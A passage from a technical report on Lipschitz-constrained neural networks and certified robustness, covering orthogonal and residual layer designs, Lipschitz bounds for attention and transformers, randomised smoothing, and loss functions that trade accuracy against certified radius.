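| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 16.7 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 21.5 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The sine–cosine network had the lowest loss at the seven largest bounds. CPL had the lowest loss at the three smallest (10, 12.9 and 16.7), and the sine–cosine network ranked fourth of the six at L = 10. The ReLU network's loss was about 11 times CPL's at L = 10, but at the three largest bounds it was lower than the losses of all four designs that satisfy the bound by construction. The penalised product bound therefore works well with ordinary ReLU neurons when the constraint is loose, and the new activation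 matters most when the constraint is tight.

These differences had little effect on predictions. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every bound. Even a loss of 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ means the model gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%.

A lower loss at a larger bound also doesn't imply more robustness. An image with a cross-entropy of 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ has a margin of at least 8.1, which gives a certified radius of at least 0.57 at L = 10. At L = 100, a cross-entropy of 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ implies a margin between 18.6 and 20.8, which gives a certified radius of at most 0.15. The comparison is therefore useful for choosing between methods at the same L, but not for choosing L.

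### Results for autoencoders

The differences were clearer for autoencoders, networks that compress an input to a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Kuang and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant to 1 and trained on MNIST. Their reference was principal component analysis (PCA), which projects each image onto the few directions in which the data vary most and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel on the training images, in thousandths.

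| Numbers kept per image | PCA | Best other network | Sine–cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.87 | 37.87 | 33.37 |
| 16 | 27.29 | 27.29 | 22.66 |
| 32 | 17.24 | 17.24 | 13.28 |
| 64 | 9.29 | 9.28 | 7.03 |
| 128 | 4.29 | 4.27 | 3.38 |

The sine–cosine network reduced the error by 12% to 24% compared with PCA, and results on test images were similar. None of the seven other constrained networks improved on PCA by more than about 0.5%.

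Kuang and colleagues also searched for pairs of inputs with a high ratio of output change to input change. For the sine–cosine networks, the largest ratios they found were between 0.52 and 0.76, while L̂ was between 0.97 and 0.99, so the product bound was less than twice the true constant in every case. For the Sandwich networks, the largest ratios they found were only 0.11 to 0.39, compared with a bound of 1. That gap could be due to a loose bound or a weak search.

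The limit of 1 applies to a distance that each network learned, ‖U⁻¹(x − x′)‖, rather than to ordinary Euclidean distance between pixel values. Training adjusts the matrix U together with the weights. In Euclidean distance, the guaranteed bound is L̂ multiplied by the ratio of U's largest to smallest singular value, and training does not limit that ratio. If the ratio is 50, a bound of 1 in the learned distance guarantees only a bound of 50 in Euclidean distance.

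## Building the bound into the model

Penalties and projections pull a network back towards the Lipschitz bound after a training step has moved it away. A designer can instead choose an architecture that satisfies the bound for all parameter values, so the optimiser has no constraint to handle.

The composition rule behind the product bound makes this possible. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Let g_θ be such a network, with free parameters θ. Multiplying its scores by L gives a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and the problem becomes

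minimise over θ:  Σ ℓ(L·g_θ(x_i), y_i), with no constraint on θ.

Fixing each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 excludes no function in principle, because dividing any function with constant L by L gives one with constant 1. Dividing a network's outputs by L does not change its certified radius, but it changes the loss and therefore which network training produces.

ReLU and biases never raise the network's Lipschitz constant, so it is at most 1 if the largest singular value of every weight matrix is at most 1.

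### Four formulas and one matrix

The usual method trains an unrestricted matrix θ and calculates the weight matrix W from it with a formula that keeps every singular value of W at or below 1. The gradient passes through the formula to θ. After training, the designer can calculate W once and store it, so a fully connected layer takes no extra time to run.

The table applies four formulas from the tutorial by Brau and colleagues to the 2 × 2 matrix θ with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). In these formulas, A = θ − θᵀ. The product θᵀθ has rows (4, 2) and (2, 2) and eigenvalues 3 ± √5, so the singular values of θ are 2.29 and 0.87.

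| Method | Formula for W | Rows of W | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | θ / (largest singular value of θ) | (0.87, 0.44), (0, 0.44) | 1, 0.38 |
| Cayley map | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | (0, −1), (1, 0) | 1, 1 |
| Matrix exponential | I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | (0.54, 0.84), (−0.84, 0.54) | 1, 1 |
| AOL (almost-orthogonal layer) | θD^(−1/2) | (0.82, 0.50), (0, 0.50) | 1, 0.41 |

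Spectral normalisation satisfies the bound but shrinks vectors in one direction to 38% of their length. Ten such layers in a row would leave less than 0.01% of a signal that lay in the shrunken direction of each. The network's true Lipschitz constant can then be far below 1, and a certificate that assumes 1 will give a smaller radius than the true constant would allow.

An orthogonal matrix, one with WᵀW = I, avoids this because it preserves the length of every vector: ‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = ‖v‖². The Cayley map and the matrix exponential both produce orthogonal matrices from the matrix A with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The Cayley map gives a quarter turn. Its columns, (0, 1) and (−1, 0), have length 1 and dot product 0, so it is orthogonal. The exponential gives a turn of 1 radian, with entries cos 1 and ± sin 1.

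Neither formula uses the diagonal of θ, and neither can produce every orthogonal matrix. Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley map cannot produce matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, which include the half turn and every reflection. The exponential of a real matrix can produce the half turn but no reflection.

AOL needs no inverse, series or power method. D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. Here the sums are 6 and 4, so the formula divides the first column of θ by √6 and the second by 2. This works for any matrix because WᵀW has the same eigenvalues as D⁻¹θᵀθ. The absolute values in each row of that matrix add up to 1, and no eigenvalue can exceed the largest such sum. If the columns of θ are orthogonal, D contains their squared lengths and W is exactly orthogonal. *LipNeXt* reports that AOL layers end up nearly orthogonal after training.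 The formula printed in that paper omits the square root, so it would turn the one-entry matrix 0.5 into 2 and break the bound.

Convolutional layers are harder to make orthogonal. A convolution is multiplication by a huge matrix that repeats the same few weights, and orthogonalising that matrix directly would destroy the pattern. A Fourier transform splits it into one small matrix per frequency, and the Cayley map can then be applied to each. Every layer then needs a forward and an inverse transform, even after training. SOC, the convolutional version of the matrix exponential, instead adds up the first terms of the exponential series for every new input, so there is no finished weight matrix to store.

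### Residual layers with a constant of 1

An ordinary residual connection, x + g(x), only guarantees a constant of 1 + Lip(g). CPL, the convex potential layer, guarantees 1 by subtracting a term with a particular form:

f(x) = x − τ θᵀ max(0, θx + b), with τ = 2/‖θ‖².

Here ‖θ‖ is the largest singular value of θ. For the proof, let u be a change in the input and p the resulting change in the ReLU outputs. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input or in the opposite direction, so p·(θu) ≥ ‖p‖². Then

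‖u − τθᵀp‖² = ‖u‖² − 2τ p·(θu) + τ²‖θᵀp‖² ≤ ‖u‖² − τ(2 − τ‖θ‖²)‖p‖².

The last term is zero at τ = 2/‖θ‖² and lowers the total for any smaller positive τ, so the output change is never longer than u.

SLL, a related layer, replaces the single number ‖θ‖² with the row sums that AOL uses: f(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹ max(0, θᵀx + b). It therefore needs no power method and can scale each neuron separately. CPL and SLL are two of the four designs with a built-in bound that Kuang and colleagues compared with penalised networks.

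### Staying orthogonal and approaching orthogonality

An optimiser can also train W directly while keeping it orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step does not preserve orthogonality. Starting from the identity, a step of 0.1 in the direction A gives a matrix with rows (1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 1), which stretches every vector by a factor of 1.005. Multiplying by this matrix a thousand times would stretch vectors by a factor of about 145. Multiplying by the exponential of 0.1A instead rotates vectors by 0.1 radian without changing their lengths.

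For a general orthogonal matrix W with gradient G, the optimiser computes the skew-symmetric matrix A = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2, which represents the part of the gradient that points along the set of orthogonal matrices. It then replaces W with W exp(−ηA), where η is the learning rate.

Calculating a matrix exponential at every step takes too long for large networks. Large models train with small steps, for which two to four terms of the power series after the identity are enough, so *LipNeXt* computes only those. For a 2 × 2 matrix at the size limit for two terms, the error in length is about 2 parts in 10 million. These errors add up, so the method replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per pass through the data. Leaving out that correction lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3% at ε = 36/255.

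The Parseval penalty of Cisse and colleagues makes weight matrices only approximately orthogonal. It adds (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss for each weight matrix W, where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Brau and colleagues show that, with the right step size, gradient descent on this penalty alone is Björck iteration, a standard orthogonalisation algorithm. Each step changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. Over five steps, the 0.38 from the table would become 0.55, 0.74, 0.91, 0.99 and then 0.9997.

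During training, however, the loss also changes the weights. Suppose a layer has a single weight w, β is 0.5, and raising w lowers the loss at a rate of 0.1. The two effects balance where w(w² − 1) = 0.1, at w ≈ 1.047. The product bound for twenty such layers is then 2.5 rather than 1.

### What norm-constrained ReLU layers cannot represent

Limiting each layer separately can exclude functions that satisfy the overall bound. The absolute value function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse showed in 2019 that ReLU networks whose weight matrices have norms of at most 1 cannot represent it.

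A ReLU network whose weights have norm at most 1 cannot represent |x|, because ReLU discards part of the signal. Consider one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ w_r max(0, v_r x + b_r), where the vectors v and w each have length at most 1. The slope at x is the sum of w_r v_r over the active neurons. It can have size 1 only if every neuron with a nonzero v_r is active, since otherwise the active entries of v have length less than 1. The function |x| has slope −1 left of zero and +1 right of it, so all of these neurons would have to be active on both sides. But then the slope would be the same on both sides. In a deeper network, the same argument shows that one layer after another must act as a linear function.

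The largest multiple of |x| that one hidden layer can represent is |x|/2. Suppose a classifier uses the score |x| − 1 to separate inputs within 1 of the origin from those farther away. At x = 3, the boundary is 2 away, but a network limited to half this score outputs 1, so a Lipschitz bound of 1 certifies a radius of only 1.

The GroupSort activation divides neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, it turns (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the vector's length. Given x/√2 and −x/√2, a pair outputs |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, which weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 combine into |x|.

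A residual connection lets ReLU do the same. With θ = 1 and b = 0, the CPL layer is x − 2 max(0, x) = −|x|. With two inputs and θ = (−1, 1)/√2, it outputs their maximum and minimum, as GroupSort does.

Maxima and minima matter because of a theorem that Anil and colleagues adapted from the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. It concerns a family of functions with constant at most 1 on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The family can approximate every function with constant at most 1 as closely as desired if it meets two conditions. It must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members, and for any two inputs and any pair of values the bound allows there, it must contain a function that takes those values. The McShane–Whitney formula makes this plausible because f_high is a minimum of simple cones. Anil and colleagues applied the theorem to GroupSort networks, but Brau and colleagues caution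 that the proof uses distance measured by the largest coordinate and does not carry over directly to Euclidean certificates.

*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves the Euclidean result for networks of CPL-type layers with ReLU. In the first theorem, width and depth can grow and the opening linear map can have any norm, as long as the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The theorem does not cover common implementations, which limit that map's norm to 1. A second design restricts every part explicitly and needs a width of only d + 3 for d inputs (787 for MNIST), but its depth can be arbitrarily large. Neither theorem gives the network size needed to reach a given accuracy.

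Both theorems are about functions with a single output. The proof fails for score vectors because two vectors have no natural maximum. Murari and colleagues show that their networks can approximate vector-valued functions with Lipschitz constant 1, but the approximating networks may exceed that bound.

A two-class problem needs only one score, so the theorems cover it fully. With more classes, a designer could train a separate network for each score. The gap between two scores can then shrink at a rate of up to 2 instead of √2, so the certified radius for a given margin falls from M(x)/√2 to M(x)/2.

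### From layer comparisons to LipNeXt

By 2024 there were enough designs for 1-Lipschitz layers to warrant a systematic comparison. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, by Bernd Prach, Fabio Brau and colleagues, compares their memory use, speed and certified accuracy. Murari and colleagues cite it as evidence that residual layers such as CPL use computation more efficiently than the alternatives.

Later networks have improved on those results. *LipNeXt* collects the figures below, which are for CIFAR-10 without generated images. BRONet builds its orthogonal matrices from reflections.

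| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
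| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

The layer formula probably explains only part of these differences. When seven earlier types of network were all trained with generated images, their certified accuracies at ε = 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. Cayley reached 77.7%, close to BRONet's 78.3%. A network that used a penalty on its Lipschitz bound instead of a built-in constraint reached 78.1%.

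LipNeXt trains orthogonal matrices with the updates described above. These updates don't work on convolution kernels, so the network has to combine neighbouring pixels in another way. Its designers prove that a convolution on one channel, with the image edges wrapped around, preserves the length of every input only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry of 1 or −1. Averaging two neighbouring pixels, for example, erases a pattern that alternates between 1 and −1. A kernel with a single nonzero entry just shifts the image, so LipNeXt uses shifts.

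Each block multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in one of four directions, and undoes the first multiplication. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. On CIFAR-10, the large network's clean accuracy was 85.0%. It fell to 62.2% without shifts and to 79.0% when every channel shifted, perhaps because the network then lost information about the features' original positions.

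With generated images, a LipNeXt of 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.7% certified accuracy at ε = 36/255. On ImageNet, its designers trained separate models for two perturbation sizes:

| Network | Parameters | ε = 36/255: clean, certified | ε = 1: clean, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3%, 37.6% | Not reported |
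| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3%, 40.7% | Not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

At the smaller ε, the model with 2 billion parameters gained only half a percentage point of certified accuracy over a BRONet that had 86 million parameters and used generated images. At ε = 1, its advantage was larger, at 8 points over LiResNet. Width helped more than depth. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet at ε = 1, quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Quadrupling the depth from 32 to 128 blocks at a width of 2,048 raised it from 26.2% to 26.8%.

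### Why attention has no finite constant

Transformers represent each piece of text or image as a vector called a token. Their attention layers replace every token with a weighted average of linearly transformed tokens. The weights are a softmax of dot products between tokens, so the input determines both the vectors being averaged and their weights.

Suppose tokens are single numbers, all the layer's own weights are 1, and a token x attends to two others with values R and −R. The two weights are proportional to e^(Rx) and e^(−Rx), and the output is

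R · (e^(Rx) − e^(−Rx)) / (e^(Rx) + e^(−Rx)) = R tanh(Rx).

Suppose a number x attends to two tokens, R and −R, which serve as both keys and values. Dot-product attention then outputs R tanh(Rx), whose slope at x = 0 is R². With R = 10, moving x from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to 7.6. If x also attends to itself, as in self-attention, the slope at 0 is (1 + 2R²)/3. Both slopes grow without limit as R grows, so no finite Lipschitz bound L holds for all inputs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves this for dot-product self-attention in general.

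A finite bound exists when all tokens have length at most R. *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data* (2026) gives one proportional to R² for changes to the attending token while the others stay fixed, and the example above attains it. If every token can change at once, the bound also depends on the number of tokens n. *How Smooth Is Attention?* shows that on any closed and bounded set, the Lipschitz constant grows at most in proportion to √n, and that this rate is accurate for reasonable sequence lengths.

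Replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens makes the Lipschitz constant finite, but Brau and colleagues note that the resulting bound also worsens with sequence length. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Some image models use no attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces it with shifts in a vision transformer, much as LipNeXt does.

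### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept attention and enforced a bound throughout training. They made four changes to a standard transformer:

- Each of the N residual blocks outputs (N − 1)/N · x + 1/N · block(x), which has a constant of at most 1 if the block does.
- Attention divides the dot products by the token dimension d instead of √d. This gives a constant of 1 if the inputs have size at most 1, where size is the root mean square of a token's entries.
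- The network has no layer normalisation, the usual step that rescales each token, because its slope has no limit when a token's entries are nearly equal.
- After every update, the training program limits the singular values of the weight matrices.

The choice of optimiser affected how much accuracy the model lost under a given bound. Muon limits the largest singular value of each update to the learning rate, so ordinary weight decay at rate λ keeps the largest singular value of every weight matrix at or below 1/λ. Muon gave lower losses and lower bounds than AdamW, the more common optimiser.

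A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next token in Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 reached 21.2%, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Allowing larger weights raised accuracy to 36.5% but also raised the bound to 10¹¹⁰. Matching the unconstrained model's accuracy required four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

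A bound of that size is too large to certify anything. It comes from adding and multiplying worst cases over all layers, and attention makes it larger because attention's constant depends on how large the previous layers' outputs can get. Newhouse and colleagues suspect the bound is loose. The largest activation they observed in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one. Even the bound of 10 offers little protection against changed words. Token vectors in this model have size at most 1, so swapping one word for another can move a vector by up to 2, and the output may then move by up to 20.

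Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, redesigned the attention layer on the same principle as CPL. For a token x and context tokens y_j, their layer is

f(x) = x − η Σ s_j A y_j,

where the s_j are the softmax of the dot products x·(A y_j). The sum is the gradient of a convex function of x, whose slope changes at a rate of at most max ‖A y_j‖². A step of η ≤ 2/max ‖A y_j‖² therefore never increases the distance between two values of x. In the example with R and −R, choosing η = 1/R² gives x − tanh(Rx)/R, whose slope stays between 0 and 1.

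This bound of 1 covers changes to x while the context stays fixed. For changes to the context, the constant is finite but depends on the set of inputs and the number of layers. Furuya and colleagues prove that, for a single output, such transformers can approximate any function with the same two Lipschitz bounds, however many tokens the context has. They report no experiments and acknowledge that η depends on the range of each layer's inputs, which is hard to estimate in practice. They cite another 2026 proposal, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, that builds attention from similar convex functions.

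### Averaging over Gaussian noise

A designer can also impose a Lipschitz bound on a finished model, including a transformer, without changing its layers. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the model predicts most often. Let h be the original classifier, σ the standard deviation of the noise and z a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The smoothed score for class c is

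p_c(x) = the probability that h(x + σz) = c.

Although h jumps at class boundaries, p_c changes gradually. If x moves in a direction u of length 1, p_c changes at a rate of 1/σ times the average of u·z, counting only the draws that h assigns to class c and treating the rest as zero. The number u·z has a standard normal distribution. For a given p_c, the average is largest when h assigns class c to exactly the draws with the highest u·z. It then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p_c)), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal number falls below a given value. Therefore

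rate of change of p_c ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(p_c)) / σ.

The density φ is never above 0.4, so p_c has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.4/σ, whatever h is.

Transforming the scores gives a larger certified radius. Let G_c = Φ⁻¹(p_c). Since the slope of Φ⁻¹ at p_c is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_c)), the two factors cancel and G_c has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The lead of the most likely class a over the runner-up b, G_a − G_b, can shrink at a rate of at most 2/σ. The prediction is therefore stable within

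(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)].

With σ = 0.5, p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The bound on the untransformed probabilities gives only 0.50.

More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant but also makes the inputs harder to classify, which brings p_a and p_b closer together. The exact probabilities are unknown, so the designer has to estimate them from samples, and the certificate can be wrong. *LipNeXt* reports that the usual rate of false certificates is below 0.1% and that certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model. A network with a built-in bound needs one run and no sampling.

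The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same class, the designer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p_a is at least 0.9993. At σ = 0.5, this certifies a radius of 1.6. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises only to 1.9.

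## Setting the balance between accuracy and robustness

The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to L, so halving L does not by itself enlarge any certified radius. In the two-point example, with labels −1 and +1 at inputs 0 and 1, the fitted scores are −1 and 1 at L = 2, and −0.5 and 0.5 at L = 1. Halving L also halves the margin, and the decision boundary stays 0.5 from each point.

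Rescaling a finished network's weights can give it any Lipschitz constant without making it more robust. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, warn against dividing each layer's weights by its Lipschitz constant after training, because the outputs shrink by the product of the divisors. A network with a bound of one million and a margin of 10 would end up with a bound of 1 and a margin of 0.00001.

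The Lipschitz bound L matters during training because the loss depends on the scale of the scores. L and the loss together set the balance between accuracy and robustness.

### How L moves the boundary

The two-point example is too symmetric to show this. Suppose instead that nine training examples lie at input 0 with label +1, and one lies at input 1 with label −1. The loss is the two-class cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))). The best function falls by the full L between the two inputs, and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

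e^(f(0)) = 4 + √(16 + 9e^L), with f(1) = f(0) − L.

| L | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Certified radius at 0 | Certified radius at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.57 | 0.57 | 1.29 | None (wrong class) |
| 4 | 3.28 | −0.72 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 6.11 | −3.89 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

When L is below log 17 ≈ 2.83, the solution misclassifies the single example and labels everything near it as +1. Clean accuracy is then 90%, but the other nine examples are farther from the boundary. As L grows, the boundary moves towards the midpoint.

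The best L depends on ε. At ε = 1, the certified accuracy is 90% for L = 2 and 0% for L = 4 and L = 10. At ε = 0.3, it is 90% for L = 2 and L = 4, and 100% for L = 10.

### Temperature

Many designers fix L at 1, because layers with a built-in bound make that easy, and adjust the loss instead. They divide the scores by a temperature t before the softmax:

loss = t · cross-entropy(softmax(f(x)/t), y).

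If f has Lipschitz constant L, then f/t, where t is the temperature, has constant L/t. Training with a bound of 4 and a temperature of 2 therefore gives the same classifier as training with a bound of 2 and a temperature of 1. The factor t multiplies the whole training loss, so it doesn't change the solution, but it does change the step size and the weight of the loss relative to any added penalty.

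Papers differ on whether a high temperature favours accuracy or robustness. In this report, a high temperature t favours robustness. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) instead multiplies the scores by a temperature τ = 1/t, so a high τ favours accuracy. *LipSSD* (2026) also uses τ when it applies the method to object detection, but it scales only the classification part of the loss and leaves the part that positions the boxes unchanged.

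The earlier scores of 3.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.5 for fox show why. The table gives the cross-entropy for two possible labels. The slope is how fast the full loss, including the factor t, falls as the labelled class's score rises. It equals 1 minus that class's probability.

| Label | Cross-entropy, t = 0.5 | Slope, t = 0.5 | Cross-entropy, t = 2 | Slope, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (prediction correct) | 0.025 | 0.024 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
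| Dog (prediction wrong) | 4.02 | 0.98 | 1.50 | 0.78 |

At t = 0.5, the wrong prediction has 40 times as much influence on the next update as the correct one, so training uses the function's limited slope mainly to correct errors. At t = 2, it has only twice as much influence, so training also enlarges the margins of examples the model already classifies correctly, even if that leaves some others wrong.

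### An offset for the correct class

The second control is an offset m, which the designer subtracts from the correct class's score before calculating the loss. The correct class's score must then exceed the others by m to give the same loss as a tie would without the offset. According to Brau and colleagues, Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed the original form of this loss, and Prach and Lampert added the temperature.

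Brau and colleagues give m = √2·L·ε as a typical value. A perturbation of size ε can reduce the correct class's lead over any other class by at most this amount. The loss with this offset is therefore at least the highest cross-entropy an attacker could cause within distance ε.

For the cat example with L = 2 and ε = 0.5, the offset is 1.41, which gives a loss of 0.64. The true maximum loss over all score changes of the allowed length is 0.56. The general bound from the section on distances, which adds Lip(ℓ)·L·ε to the clean loss, gave 1.61. The offset therefore approximates the worst case much more closely than the general bound does, and it requires no search for perturbations.

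Multiplying L, t and m by the same number changes nothing but the scale of the scores. The three settings therefore amount to two choices:

- L/t sets how sharply the loss distinguishes wrong predictions from correct ones.
- m/(√2·L) is the radius that the offset corresponds to.

In practice, the best offset can be much larger than the formula suggests. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried offsets from 0.5 to 3 on a network whose layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and chose 2. That corresponds to a radius of about 1.4, ten times the ε of 36/255 at which they mainly compare models. The network cannot reach such a margin on most images, so the offset keeps pushing it to enlarge its margins throughout training.

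### The hinge loss

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so every example keeps some influence. The hinge loss does reach zero:

loss = max(0, √2·L·ε − M(x)).

The loss is zero once the certified radius reaches ε. In the cat example, the margin is 2. With L = 2, the loss is 0 at ε = 0.5 and 0.26 at ε = 0.8. Examples beyond the target margin no longer affect training, which leaves more of the function's slope for the others. The loss needs no temperature, because only the ratio of the target margin to L matters.

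Béthune and colleagues also use a combination called HKR. For two classes, it is

−y f(x) + α · max(0, m − y f(x)).

The first term rewards a larger margin without limit, and the second penalises examples below the target m. Raising α shifts the balance towards accuracy.

### An extra class for uncertified inputs

GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, builds the certificate into the classifier's output by adding a "not certified" class. This class's score is the highest score among the classes other than the predicted one, plus √2·L̂·ε, which is the lead that another class could make up within distance ε. The model certifies its prediction exactly when the added class doesn't have the highest score.

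With L̂ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the extra score in the cat example is 1.0 + 1.41 = 2.41. Cat's score of 3.0 is still higher, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.8, the extra score rises to 3.26, which exceeds cat's score, so the model abstains.

Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including "not certified", which is never the correct label. Because the "not certified" score depends on the Lipschitz bound L̂, gradient descent lowers the loss both by enlarging margins and by reducing L̂. The designer chooses only ε, and training finds a suitable combination of scale and slope. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 36/255, L̂ ended at 15.8, while a search showed that the true constant was at least 11.0. An L̂ of 15.8 is not evidence of fragility, because rescaling all the scores changes L̂ without changing which inputs are certified.

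Leino and colleagues obtained better certified accuracy with a variant modelled on TRADES. Its loss adds the ordinary cross-entropy to a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs with and without the extra class, so the designer must again choose a weight. A later method, EMMA, instead adjusts the offset for each rival class so that training increases the lead over the classes that are close.

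### Logit annealing

Another way to increase margins is to subtract a multiple of the margin from the cross-entropy whenever the prediction is correct. Lai and colleagues found three faults in this approach, which they call certificate regularisation. The gradient jumps at the point where a prediction becomes correct, examples with large margins come to dominate the updates, and the model tends to give up clean accuracy for larger margins. Their logit annealing loss instead reduces the influence of examples with large margins:

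loss = −t · (1 − p)^β · log p,

where p is the correct class's probability after applying the offset and the temperature. They use t = 0.75, m = 2 and β = 5. With two classes, the factor (1 − p)^5 is 0.71 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.03 at a margin of 2. The loss therefore fades out between margins of 1 and 2.

They argue theoretically that a Lipschitz bound limits a model's complexity, which sets a lower bound on the average margin loss. The formula for this lower bound contains the average length of the inputs, which is in the tens for CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1. At L = 1 and a target margin of 1, the lower bound is far below zero and rules nothing out. Their observation that no training margin exceeded 2.0, even when they gave the margin more weight, is better support.

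The table compares logit annealing with cross-entropy on a small network with orthogonal layers.

| Data set | Loss | Clean accuracy | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit annealing | 76.9% | 63.4% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit annealing | 48.6% | 35.4% | 16.1% |
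| Tiny-ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0% | 26.3% | 10.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Logit annealing | 39.4% | 28.1% | 11.6% |

Certified accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The annealing factor, β, probably explains little of this gain. When Lai and colleagues raised β from 1 to 7 on CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 36/255 stayed between 35.5% and 35.7%, and at 108/255 it fell from 17.2% to 16.1%. A designer with limited time would do better to tune the temperature and offset first.

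### What 1-Lipschitz classifiers can achieve

Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 have a reputation for low accuracy, which Béthune and colleagues attribute to the loss rather than the constraint. They prove that for any two-class classifier whose two regions are closed sets, some function with constant 1 has the right sign everywhere. One such function is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. A network with constant 1 can therefore classify every input correctly if the classes are some distance apart.

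Two demanding tasks illustrate this. One network learned a boundary in the shape of a Koch snowflake, a curve with corners at every scale. Another reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

The result does not determine how large the margins are, because rescaling an ordinary network to a Lipschitz constant of 1 leaves it just as fragile. For a given set of predictions, the signed distance to the decision boundary certifies the largest possible radius at every input, because that radius equals the input's true distance to the boundary.

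The loss determines which function training prefers. At a very high temperature t, the two-class cross-entropy is approximately

log 2 − y f(x)/(2t).

Minimising the loss then means maximising the average of y f(x), so every example counts equally, whether the prediction is right or wrong. Béthune and colleagues call this average the mean certifiable robustness. It adds the certified radii of correct predictions and subtracts those of wrong ones.

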